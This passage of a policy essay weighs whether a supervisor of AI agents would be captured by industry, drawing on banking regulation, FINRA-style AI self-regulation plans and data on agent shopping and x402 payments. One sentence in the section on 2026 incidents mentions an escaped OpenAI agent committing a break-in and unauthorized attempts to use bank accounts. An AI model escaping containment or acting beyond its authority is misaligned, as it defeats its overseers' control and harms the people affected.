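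The lessons about follow-up probably carry over best, because they concern how organizations behave. The IMF's own chief economist gave it a specific warning, but no one was responsible for pursuing it. The British committee had studied the right kind of fund but left some of those funds out, and another regulator was responsible for the pension schemes behind them. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners were still collecting evidence when the bank failed. A law creating an ecosystem-level supervisor could name an official who must answer each serious warning, set a deadline for the answer, and let the supervisor ask for data from any firm that runs agents at scale. These measures don't require better forecasting, but they would not protect officials from political pressure to leave a booming industry alone.

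## Would the supervisor be captured?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to put the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. Officials who leave a booming industry alone may have been captured, or they may have misjudged the risk. Critics expect AI companies to capture any supervisor of AI agents because the companies are rich, few in number and better informed than officials. Most supporters concede the danger but disagree about which safeguards would contain it.

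### How an industry wins over its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose weakening a rule would save five companies $100 million each and cost 100 million people $8 each. The public would lose $800 million so that the companies could gain $500 million. But each company can profitably spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon opposing the change to save $8. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit.

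A regulator also depends on the industry for information and staff. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the knowledge gap between regulators and firms is wider in AI than in finance and likely to grow. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, a plan modeled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, Thomas (2026) puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year. Few government agencies can match that, and officials who hope to earn it later may avoid offending potential employers.

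Refusing to hire from the industry also has drawbacks. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing office, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months.

A supervisor can also become dependent on the firms that fund it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks, was funded by fees from the firms it examined. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, had been paying 12% to 15% of the agency's budget, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Congress abolished the agency after the crisis. Fees don't always make a regulator lenient, but losing Washington Mutual's fees would have hurt this one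 badly.

The last route to capture is cultural and requires no job offer or threat. James Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators can adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire their status or spend a lot of time with them. Former lab employees at an AI supervisor might share the labs' view of which dangers are interesting and neglect a dull one, such as thousands of purchasing agents depending on the same model.

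Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts about these routes to capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, the power to decide which issues officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned open advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and seven mentioned the industry's status. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none. The sample was small, and the interviews record what the experts believed before any of the 2026 proposals existed.

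### Telling capture from ordinary influence

Companies are entitled to argue their case, and a regulator who listens may write a better rule. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, therefore sets a test for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

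Silicon Valley Bank is a good case for trying the test. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the size at which banks faced the strictest post-crisis rules. Congress did so in 2018, and the Federal Reserve loosened its own rules the next year. Becker's intent is clear, but his effect is less so, because many other banks and members of both parties supported the law. It is also uncertain how much the public lost, since tougher requirements might not have saved the bank. The examiners' delays are an even weaker case because, although they suited the bank, the official reviews attributed them to caution and slow procedure.

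Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefit without eliminating it. Only strong capture is a reason to have no supervisor.

### What researchers have found in banking

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, uses a natural experiment to compare federal and state bank examiners in America. Many state-chartered banks alternate between the two on a fixed schedule that the banks cannot choose, and both kinds of examiner apply the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of the downgrades. In states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and banks repaid less of their government aid.

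These results look like capture, but the researchers found no sign that examiners were trying to win jobs at banks. State officials seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An examiner who goes easy on a town's main lender may be trying to protect the town. A national AI supervisor might go easy on a company whose shares prop up the stock market for a similar reason.

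Other work on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, is also less damning than its reputation. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of bank regulators through their published résumés. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks were rewarding leniency with jobs. This suggests that banks were paying for people who understood strict rules, which gives regulators a different bad incentive, to make rules complicated. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. On the whole, those who later joined law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively.

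The evidence on lobbying is worse for the regulators. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, 2012) compared mortgage lenders between 2000 and 2007. Those that lobbied hardest on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes and expanded faster, and defaults in 2008 were higher in areas where their lending had grown fastest. Risky lenders have more reason to lobby, so the lobbying may not have caused the risk. But *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Thomas Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were about 45% less likely to take action against banks that lobbied, although those banks were riskier than their peers. Lambert tried to rule out reverse causation with statistical methods that depend on assumptions nobody can fully check.

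A ban on officials taking industry jobs might therefore do less to prevent the capture of an AI supervisor than the ban's advocates hope. Recording every contact between a company and the official deciding its case could help more.

### Why good times are dangerous

An ordinary bank examiner can sometimes point to a bank that changed course after a warning. When a macroprudential supervisor succeeds, nothing happens, and firms can argue that its precautions were a waste. The indicator in the earlier example was right in one of seven alarms, so the industry could make that argument after the other six.

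The supervisor also has to act during booms, when profits pay for lobbying and politicians enjoy the growth. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators leave for private firms at these times too. In a Federal Reserve (2025) speech on American booms and busts, Michael Barr said that officials who weaken rules often seem justified at the time, and may be "well-meaning policymakers who simply miscalculate" the long-run effects. Such a mistake is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, but it leaves the system just as fragile.

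The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) used its power to designate nonbank companies for stricter supervision mostly while memories of the 2008 crisis were fresh. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. By the end of 2018, none of the four was still designated. GE Capital was released after selling most of its business, which is arguably the kind of change designation is meant to encourage. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned its designation, ruling that the council should have considered the cost. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

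FSOC then made the power harder to use. Its 2019 guidance, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, required the council to address risky activities across an industry first. Before designating a firm, it would have to weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely the firm was to get into financial trouble. The council removed those requirements in 2023 and has since begun rewriting the guidance again. It has not designated a nonbank financial company since MetLife.

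Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs FSOC, set out a new direction in his letter for its 2025 annual report. He wrote that the council would help its member agencies look for rules that impose undue burdens and slow the economy, and that weak growth undermines financial stability. Bank regulators have also loosened their approach to AI agents, leaving agentic and generative AI out of SR 26-2, their 2026 guidance to banks on managing model risk. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, complained to House Democrats that banks would have to govern their least-understood systems by themselves.

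Whether the industry captured FSOC is debatable. MetLife won in open court, Bessent is carrying out an elected president's policy, and economists disagree about how dangerous large insurers are. But FSOC used its strongest power four times in two years and then stopped for more than a decade, which makes it a poor model for controlling risks that build up in booms. A supervisor for AI agents would need some duties that do not depend on the chair's enthusiasm, such as a legal requirement to publish a map of common exposures every year.

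### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

The most revealing political test so far concerns a different kind of body, a self-regulatory organization, which writes and enforces rules for its industry members under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is one example. Brokerage firms have to belong to it and pay for it, and the SEC can reject or change its rules. In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, proposed an AI equivalent in Lawfare. He noted that every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group with no legal powers.

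Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the idea prominent on July 14. Under his plan, leading AI companies would pay for a standards body whose board included independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Companies would submit their most capable models for safety tests up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. His rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk spoke well of the plan.

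Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would answer to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal, the plan would give both AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. The banks wanted protection from AI-driven cyberattacks, so another powerful industry had reason to want strict rules. This complicates Stigler's account, in which a few organized firms face a scattered public.

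Both plans centered on testing models one at a time, which is microprudential work, and neither would record how many hospitals or banks relied on each model. The plans are still useful evidence because an ecosystem-level supervisor would deal with the same few developers and need many of the same experts.

The industry's warm response made critics suspicious. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Kahn quotes, called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory. Graham Steele, a Treasury official in the Biden administration, drew on the history of finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026). He accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be one part of AI regulation, but not all of it. He worries about locking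 in a system that serves a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. One arrangement consistent with his view would let an industry body test models while a public supervisor, with its own staff and data, monitored the ecosystem.

The plan then stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for such an organization that circulated inside the administration, and Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, covered the stall on August 28. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed something much weaker, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the pact provides for four layers of checks, including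 outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and that it mentions possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would gain from formal standards for them, but the question is fair.

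### Three thousand firms or a handful

Critics can find plenty to cite in FINRA's own record. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than spend what compliance requires. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises in securities lawsuits, counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. But government agencies fail too. Irwin (2012) points out in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* that neither the SEC nor FINRA acted against Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud until he confessed in 2008.

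FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, while an AI body might start with a handful of developers, writes Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). If five developers shared the costs equally, each would pay 20% of the budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid of its regulator's budget.

Discipline would be harder too. FINRA can expel a small brokerage and few people will notice. Three companies hold most of the business market for language models, so suspending one of them could interrupt work at thousands of firms. The company would know that a suspension might cause the kind of outage the regulator existed to prevent.

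Thomas sees one advantage in a small group of fierce rivals, since each wants the others to face scrutiny. But they might also agree not to complain about one another. Competition law discourages such deals, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats that law as the main legal limit on self-regulation. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt safety coordination from it. A narrow exemption makes sense, because rivals need to exchange warnings about attacks, but a broad one would remove a useful defense against collusion.

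Members of a small group could also benefit from controlling who belongs, since they could set the boundary to shield themselves from rivals. Thomas and Hoefer agree that the companies should not control it. Thomas would start with developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train and let the supervising agency change the threshold.

### Do the safeguards work?

Thomas wants most of the self-regulator's board to be independent. He cites FINRA, whose board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. That majority is narrow, because if all 22 vote, a motion needs 12 votes, and a united industry has to win over only two public governors to pass one. The public governors can pass a rule over the industry's united opposition only if all 12 vote for it.

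Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, because he wants people whom the industry respects. But on a board like FINRA's, any five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate they expected to be strict. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but could not appoint its own. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, raises the related worry of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift with them.

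To solve the funding problem, Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, with a minimum and maximum rate fixed by law. This would make it hard for an angry developer to cut the regulator's funding. But it would reduce developers' influence less than Thomas suggests, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and build models.

Nguyen and colleagues go further, arguing that no AI company's money should pay for deciding what "safe" means. They compare a body funded by its members to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. Companies could still fund shared testing equipment, but they would also have to guarantee access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either the money or the access.

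A field experiment in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), supports separating auditors from the firms they check. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The researchers worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because these changes were made together, central payment may not explain the whole effect. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI model's hidden faults.

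In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes several rival private watchdogs, each testing for different dangers under the agency that knows the subject. A watchdog for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. They could audit one another, and a common minimum standard would limit how far they could compete by being lenient. The government would keep the power to block a model.

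Evidence from finance suggests that this minimum would matter a great deal. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as the rating agency Fitch won business from its two larger rivals, the rivals' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Competition between inspectors works badly when the firm under inspection picks the inspector. Frazier's design would be safer if a public agency assigned the evaluators, as the regulator did in Gujarat. It would also need an ecosystem-level supervisor to watch for failures that cross the boundaries between the specialist bodies.

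A government agency can threaten to step in. Thomas would let the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline and write the rule itself if the industry's answer was inadequate. When Congress set up American securities regulation in the 1930s, the SEC was supposed to keep its powers in reserve. Frazier recounts how self-regulation fell short and Congress gave the SEC much wider authority in 1975. So early leniency need not be permanent, though the correction took about four decades. Hoefer proposes a compulsory regime that expires after five years, which would force lawmakers to reconsider it much sooner.

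Tighter government control could expose the supervisor to political pressure. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency will follow the politics of the White House. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits for that reason. An ecosystem-level supervisor housed in an ordinary agency could escape the industry's influence and still withhold warnings because an elected official wanted good news about AI.

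### Evaluators inside the labs

While the formal plan stalled, two developers voluntarily let outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the resident examiners who work inside the largest banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other groups, each with a defined scope.

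Experience with resident examiners is mixed. In a 2009 internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim of Columbia University found that the New York Fed's supervisors were too deferential to banks, and some of the people he interviewed spoke of resident teams becoming captured. Since 2004, Congress has required many senior examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they oversaw.

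But close attention also seems to make banks safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention because of their size rank within a Federal Reserve district. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans and grew no more slowly. The study looked at hours of supervision, which examiners can provide from inside or outside the bank.

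New evaluators such as METR can publish their findings, which gives them one advantage over American bank examiners. The examiners' findings are confidential, so the public learned about Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open problems only after the bank had failed. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report, while OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. If a report marks its cuts, readers can see that the evaluator wanted to say more, even when the redactions are heavy.

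In other respects the evaluators are weaker than bank examiners, who have a legal right to see documents and can start a process that ends in a binding order. METR has access because the companies agreed to it, and neither agreement lets it order a fix. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A law that guaranteed access and let a public body choose the evaluators would remove much of that pressure while preserving their right to publish.

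They also don't do the job of an ecosystem-level supervisor, because they can't see most of the hospitals and banks that run agents. METR's presence at both companies could still help. If the same trick defeated both companies' model safeguards, METR might notice a common exposure that neither developer could see, as long as its confidentiality terms allowed it to compare the two.

### Does the industry have less influence without a supervisor?

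Thomas's main reply to fears of capture, in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, is that technology companies already shape policy through opaque lobbying. He argues that a formal body would give outsiders a defined role and make the process public.

Events in the summer of 2026 support him. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met officials at the White House to discuss how the government would handle frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the rules stayed unpublished and that smaller developers were unhappy. Six large companies signed the accord that followed in September. There was no dedicated regulator to capture, yet the companies had obtained terms that left them to police themselves. Carpenter calls the use of industry influence to weaken or prevent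 regulation "corrosive capture", the outcome that most worried the experts in Wei's study.

Still, if a formal body's membership or certificate were required to sell models, whoever controlled the body could use the law to keep rivals out, a power that lobbying alone does not offer. A captured regulator can also falsely reassure the public. People who know that nobody is checking may take their own precautions, such as keeping a second supplier, and then stop once an official body has approved the first.

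Companies' incentive to capture the supervisor therefore depends on its powers. An office that collects data on common exposures and publishes what it finds cannot exclude anyone from the market, so companies would gain little by controlling its decisions. They would be more likely to try to keep data from it or persuade Congress to cut its budget. Compulsory reporting, guaranteed funding and a fixed publication date would make both harder. Companies would gain more by controlling a body that could halt transactions across many firms, so that body would need stronger protection: public money, evaluators whom the companies do not choose, and written reasons whenever it decided not to act on a warning.

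## Is it too early to write the rules?

A body that can halt transactions across many firms needs written rules about when it may do so. Bank regulators work with agreed definitions of a bank and of capital, thresholds such as 5% of assets, and long records of how banks behave in normal times. Nobody has any equivalent for AI agents yet.

A rule that let the supervisor pause purchasing agents whenever their orders rose far above normal would have to define which programs count as purchasing agents, what level of orders is normal, and how far above that level is too far. The normal level may be the hardest to define. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a report by Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, found that agents placed 16 times as many orders at the end of November as in the first week of September. An alarm set at double the September level would probably have gone off within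 weeks and stayed on.

Reed and colleagues describe how an individual agent's behavior can also drift as its interactions accumulate, so last quarter's records may be a poor guide to what it does now. They add that regulators hold firms responsible on the assumption that firms can foresee and control the risks of what they do, an assumption that autonomous AI weakens.

### The Collingridge dilemma

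David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

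Collingridge wanted governments to favor decisions that they could easily reverse, and to look hard for early signs of a mistake. He did not conclude from the dilemma that they should wait, though people often cite it as a reason to do so. By his standard, a reporting form for agents is a good early rule, because an official can change it next year. A licensing system is riskier, because companies would build their businesses around it and then defend it.

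### Agents that shop for people

Many people use AI to help them shop, but fewer trust it to pay. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23% trust it to handle transactions. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% in a year. That figure measures visits, and most of the visitors presumably still did their own buying.

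The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report relayed in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe had processed $40 billion over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was about 0.05%. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a smaller share, one order in 6,150, or about 0.016%.

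But agent orders are growing quickly. Forter counted 197 times as many over the holiday weekend as in the 2025 peak season. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, quotes an executive at the consultancy Accenture who thinks agents could make 10% of these purchases next year. Reaching that from Stripe's 0.05% would take another 200-fold increase. Growth usually slows as the base gets larger, and much of this year's growth came from products that had barely launched, so 10% looks optimistic, though a supervisor could hardly rule it out.

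Forter's figures also show how quickly a sensible category can become obsolete. In early September, agents placed about 85% of their orders through protocols that let the agent take over the store's checkout. By late November that share had fallen to 20%. Most of the rest came from agents that fill in a store's ordinary web pages as a person would, including Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September. A rule written in early September for protocol checkouts would not have covered four-fifths of agent orders by Thanksgiving.

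### Agents that pay other software

In all these cases an agent buys from an ordinary shop on a person's behalf. The best evidence about a different kind of market, in which agents would trade with each other, comes from a payment protocol called x402. When an agent requests data from a website, the website replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and an intermediary records it on a blockchain and covers the fee.

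Enthusiasts cite hundreds of millions of these payments as proof that an agent economy exists. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced the money behind 136.7 million of them, made between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries most of the traffic. Those payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

In 21% of the payments, wallets paid themselves or money circulated in a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets. One operator spread $10,000 over 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to a single hub. The hub returned 98% of its receipts to the operator. Some internal payments may be innocent, since a company that holds wallets for many customers would leave similar traces. But only 15% of payments reached anyone outside the payer's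 group.

Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade was worth at least $188,000, the amount that reached services they could name, and at most $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove fictitious. The upper figure is about a hundred times the lower one.

Even a real sale may not involve an agent, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, therefore applied two tests to the payments that looked like commerce. The loose test counted any payer whose payments were small and varied in price. The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. On the loose test, 7.5% of the money passed, and on the strict test, 0.6%. Both tests exclude an agent that keeps buying one service at one price,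 so the true share could be higher.

Two companies with an interest in agent payments also publish low figures. Visa, which contributed to a rival protocol, estimates x402's adjusted volume at $15 million since May 2025. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, cites an outside analyst's filter for wallets that trade with themselves.

| Estimate | Period | Before filtering | After filtering |
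|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days, Base only | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million of independent trade |
| Hodge | About 16 months, three blockchains | $52.7 million | $25.6 million of likely commerce, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million looks like agents |
| Visa | Since May 2025 | Not given | $15.0 million |
| a16z crypto | 30 days | $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain | $1.6 million |

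The estimates differ because they use different filters, but all of them show a tiny market. It is also not clearly growing. Hodge found that the number of agents using x402 peaked in mid-2026 and then fell, and that they move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

It also barely resembles a market in other ways. In a market, sellers usually share customers, and many participants both buy and sell. When Ling and colleagues compared the 40 busiest recipients, a typical pair had no payers in common, and money rarely flowed back from a recipient to a payer. Coinbase's catalog for x402 listed 25,163 services on Base, but these had only 811 recipients among them. Of those recipients, 249 had earned $10 or more.

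Other payment systems are harder to observe, and finance may be further along in deploying agents. Gong (2026) writes in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that autonomous trading is moving from prototypes to early deployment, and expects most financial agents to work under human supervision in the near term.

So it is too early to write detailed rules for trade between agents. There may still be a case for an ecosystem-level supervisor, because agents can share an exposure without trading with each other. In the last week of November, Muse placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter saw, and Muse, Grok and ChatGPT together placed 90%. One bad update to Muse could change half of those orders overnight.

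### The incidents of 2026

The harm that agents have already done offers little support for a macroprudential supervisor. Supporters of early rules can cite incidents such as the July break-in by an escaped OpenAI agent, but that incident and the unauthorized attempts to use retail bank accounts were failures of single systems. They support the case for better testing, containment and identity checks. The absence of an ecosystem failure is also weak evidence against a supervisor, because when agents place only one order in several thousand, most shops would hardly notice if they all failed together.

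### Two laws that came early

The European Union and Colorado both wrote broad AI laws early and then retreated from them. Those laws mainly concerned AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Neither was about agents interacting with each other, so they offer little evidence here except about timing.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and the proposal had no section on general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add one during the negotiations. The final Act took effect in stages from August 2024, with most obligations for "high-risk" systems due on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed those obligations, came into force on July 27, six days before the deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives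 the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products.

The official reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards explaining how to comply. This was true, as Europe's standards bodies had missed their original 2025 deadline. The reason was also convenient for industry, since the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, describes the Omnibus as an attempt both to reduce the regulatory burden and to fix acknowledged implementation problems.

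Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the change. Here the missing standards might have been enough to cause it by themselves. They show that the timetable was premature, but not that the EU chose the wrong risks. The lobbying may better explain why the EU simplified other parts of the Act at the same time.

Colorado went further and replaced its law before anyone had to comply with it. The 2024 act covered developers and users of high-risk AI systems. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that the act immediately drew complaints about its broad scope, its burden on businesses and uncertainty over how to comply. Governor Jared Polis voiced reservations when he signed it, and legislators spent two years trying to revise it.

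Outside pressure then grew. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued, that the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, and that President Trump singled out the law in a December 2025 order against state AI rules. On May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the act was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement.

Colorado's rules seem to have been both premature and a target of lobbying, and politics probably decided the timing. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the changes came from a bipartisan committee, which suggests that the complaints were more than one company's grievance. But the original rules were never tried, so nobody can say that they failed in practice.

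The new law drops compulsory impact assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it keeps transparency and documentation duties, along with certain consumer rights, wherever automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. This is only one state, but duties to provide information seem to have been easier to defend than duties to assess and manage risk.

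### The price of waiting

Paech of the LSE calls delay "never neutral" because business practices become harder to undo each year. His example is the EU's 16-month postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act largely exempts systems already in use when its obligations begin, so a hiring system that reaches the market in November 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes its design. The delay therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to follow the rules.

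Agent payments may be heading the same way. Hodge points out that x402 has no built-in way to establish who is responsible for a payment. Agents can register their owners voluntarily, but most don't. Adding an identity requirement now would affect a market worth a few thousand dollars a month. If half of all online services depended on the protocol, thousands of companies would have to rewrite their software, and many would oppose the change.

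But rules can become entrenched too. If a government had required stores to serve agents only through the protocols that were common in early September, it would now be protecting a design that most shopping agents had bypassed. The entrenchment argument supports simple requirements that apply to any design, such as making agents identify whom they act for, much better than it supports detailed standards.

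### Reporting before limits

Governments that aren't ready to write a full rulebook can still require firms to report what they do. The United States did this with toxic chemicals in 1986, when Congress required factories to publish how much they released each year. The law set no limits, but reported releases fell by more than 40% over the following decade. Factories estimated their own figures, and other environmental rules also tightened, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the reporting requirement.

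Badly designed reports can leave a regulator with data it can't use, as happened in finance. After the 2008 crisis, Congress required firms to report their trades in swaps, contracts that shift financial risk from one party to another. In 2013 Scott O'Malia, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said that the agency's staff still could not find the "London Whale" trades in the data. JPMorgan had lost more than $6 billion on those trades the year before. Firms had filed their reports in formats that the agency's computers couldn't combine.

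The equivalent mistake for agents would be to collect thousands of reports in which each firm uses its own name for the same model. A short report with common identifiers for models and providers would be more useful than a long one without them.

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes the best-known case for laws that expire. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she argues that Congress passes major financial laws during crises, when it understands little about the causes, and then finds them hard to repeal. She would make such laws lapse after a fixed period unless legislators renewed them, and would give regulators more freedom to grant exemptions and experiment. The same reasoning applies to a technology too new to understand.

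John Coffee of Columbia replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that expiry dates favor the industry, because the public pays attention only after a crisis while lobbyists work every year. If a law expires during a boom, the industry only has to block its renewal.

Past laws with expiry dates offer evidence for both sides. Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002, set to expire in 2005. It has renewed the program repeatedly, and the 2005 and 2015 renewals made insurers bear more of the losses. But when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's authorization ran out in 2000, at the end of a long boom, the law that renewed it also exempted most swaps from regulation. Eight years later, swaps of this kind nearly bankrupted the insurer AIG.

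American states have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which closed agencies unless legislators renewed them, and about three dozen states soon had one. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey, *Sunset*, found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended theirs. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of work and seldom led legislators to abolish an important one.

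A supervisor of AI agents could put expiry dates on its numerical thresholds and technical definitions, which age fastest, but not on its duty to collect data. If the rules lapsed, officials would have to replace outdated rules, but they could still see what was happening.

### Powers that switch on at a stated size

Legislators could also write stronger powers now and let them take effect only when agents reach a certain scale. The EU does something similar for online platforms, which face its strictest rules once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. The retailers Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations as very large platforms, and the EU's General Court ruled against both in 2025. A number fixed in advance gave them less to dispute than the open-ended judgment that MetLife successfully challenged in its case against the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC).

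However, companies respond to thresholds. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that American banks just below a regulatory cutoff slowed their growth. An AI company could stay below a threshold by splitting its business or changing what it counts. Some x402 services already let buyers settle many purchases with one payment, which would keep a count of transactions low.

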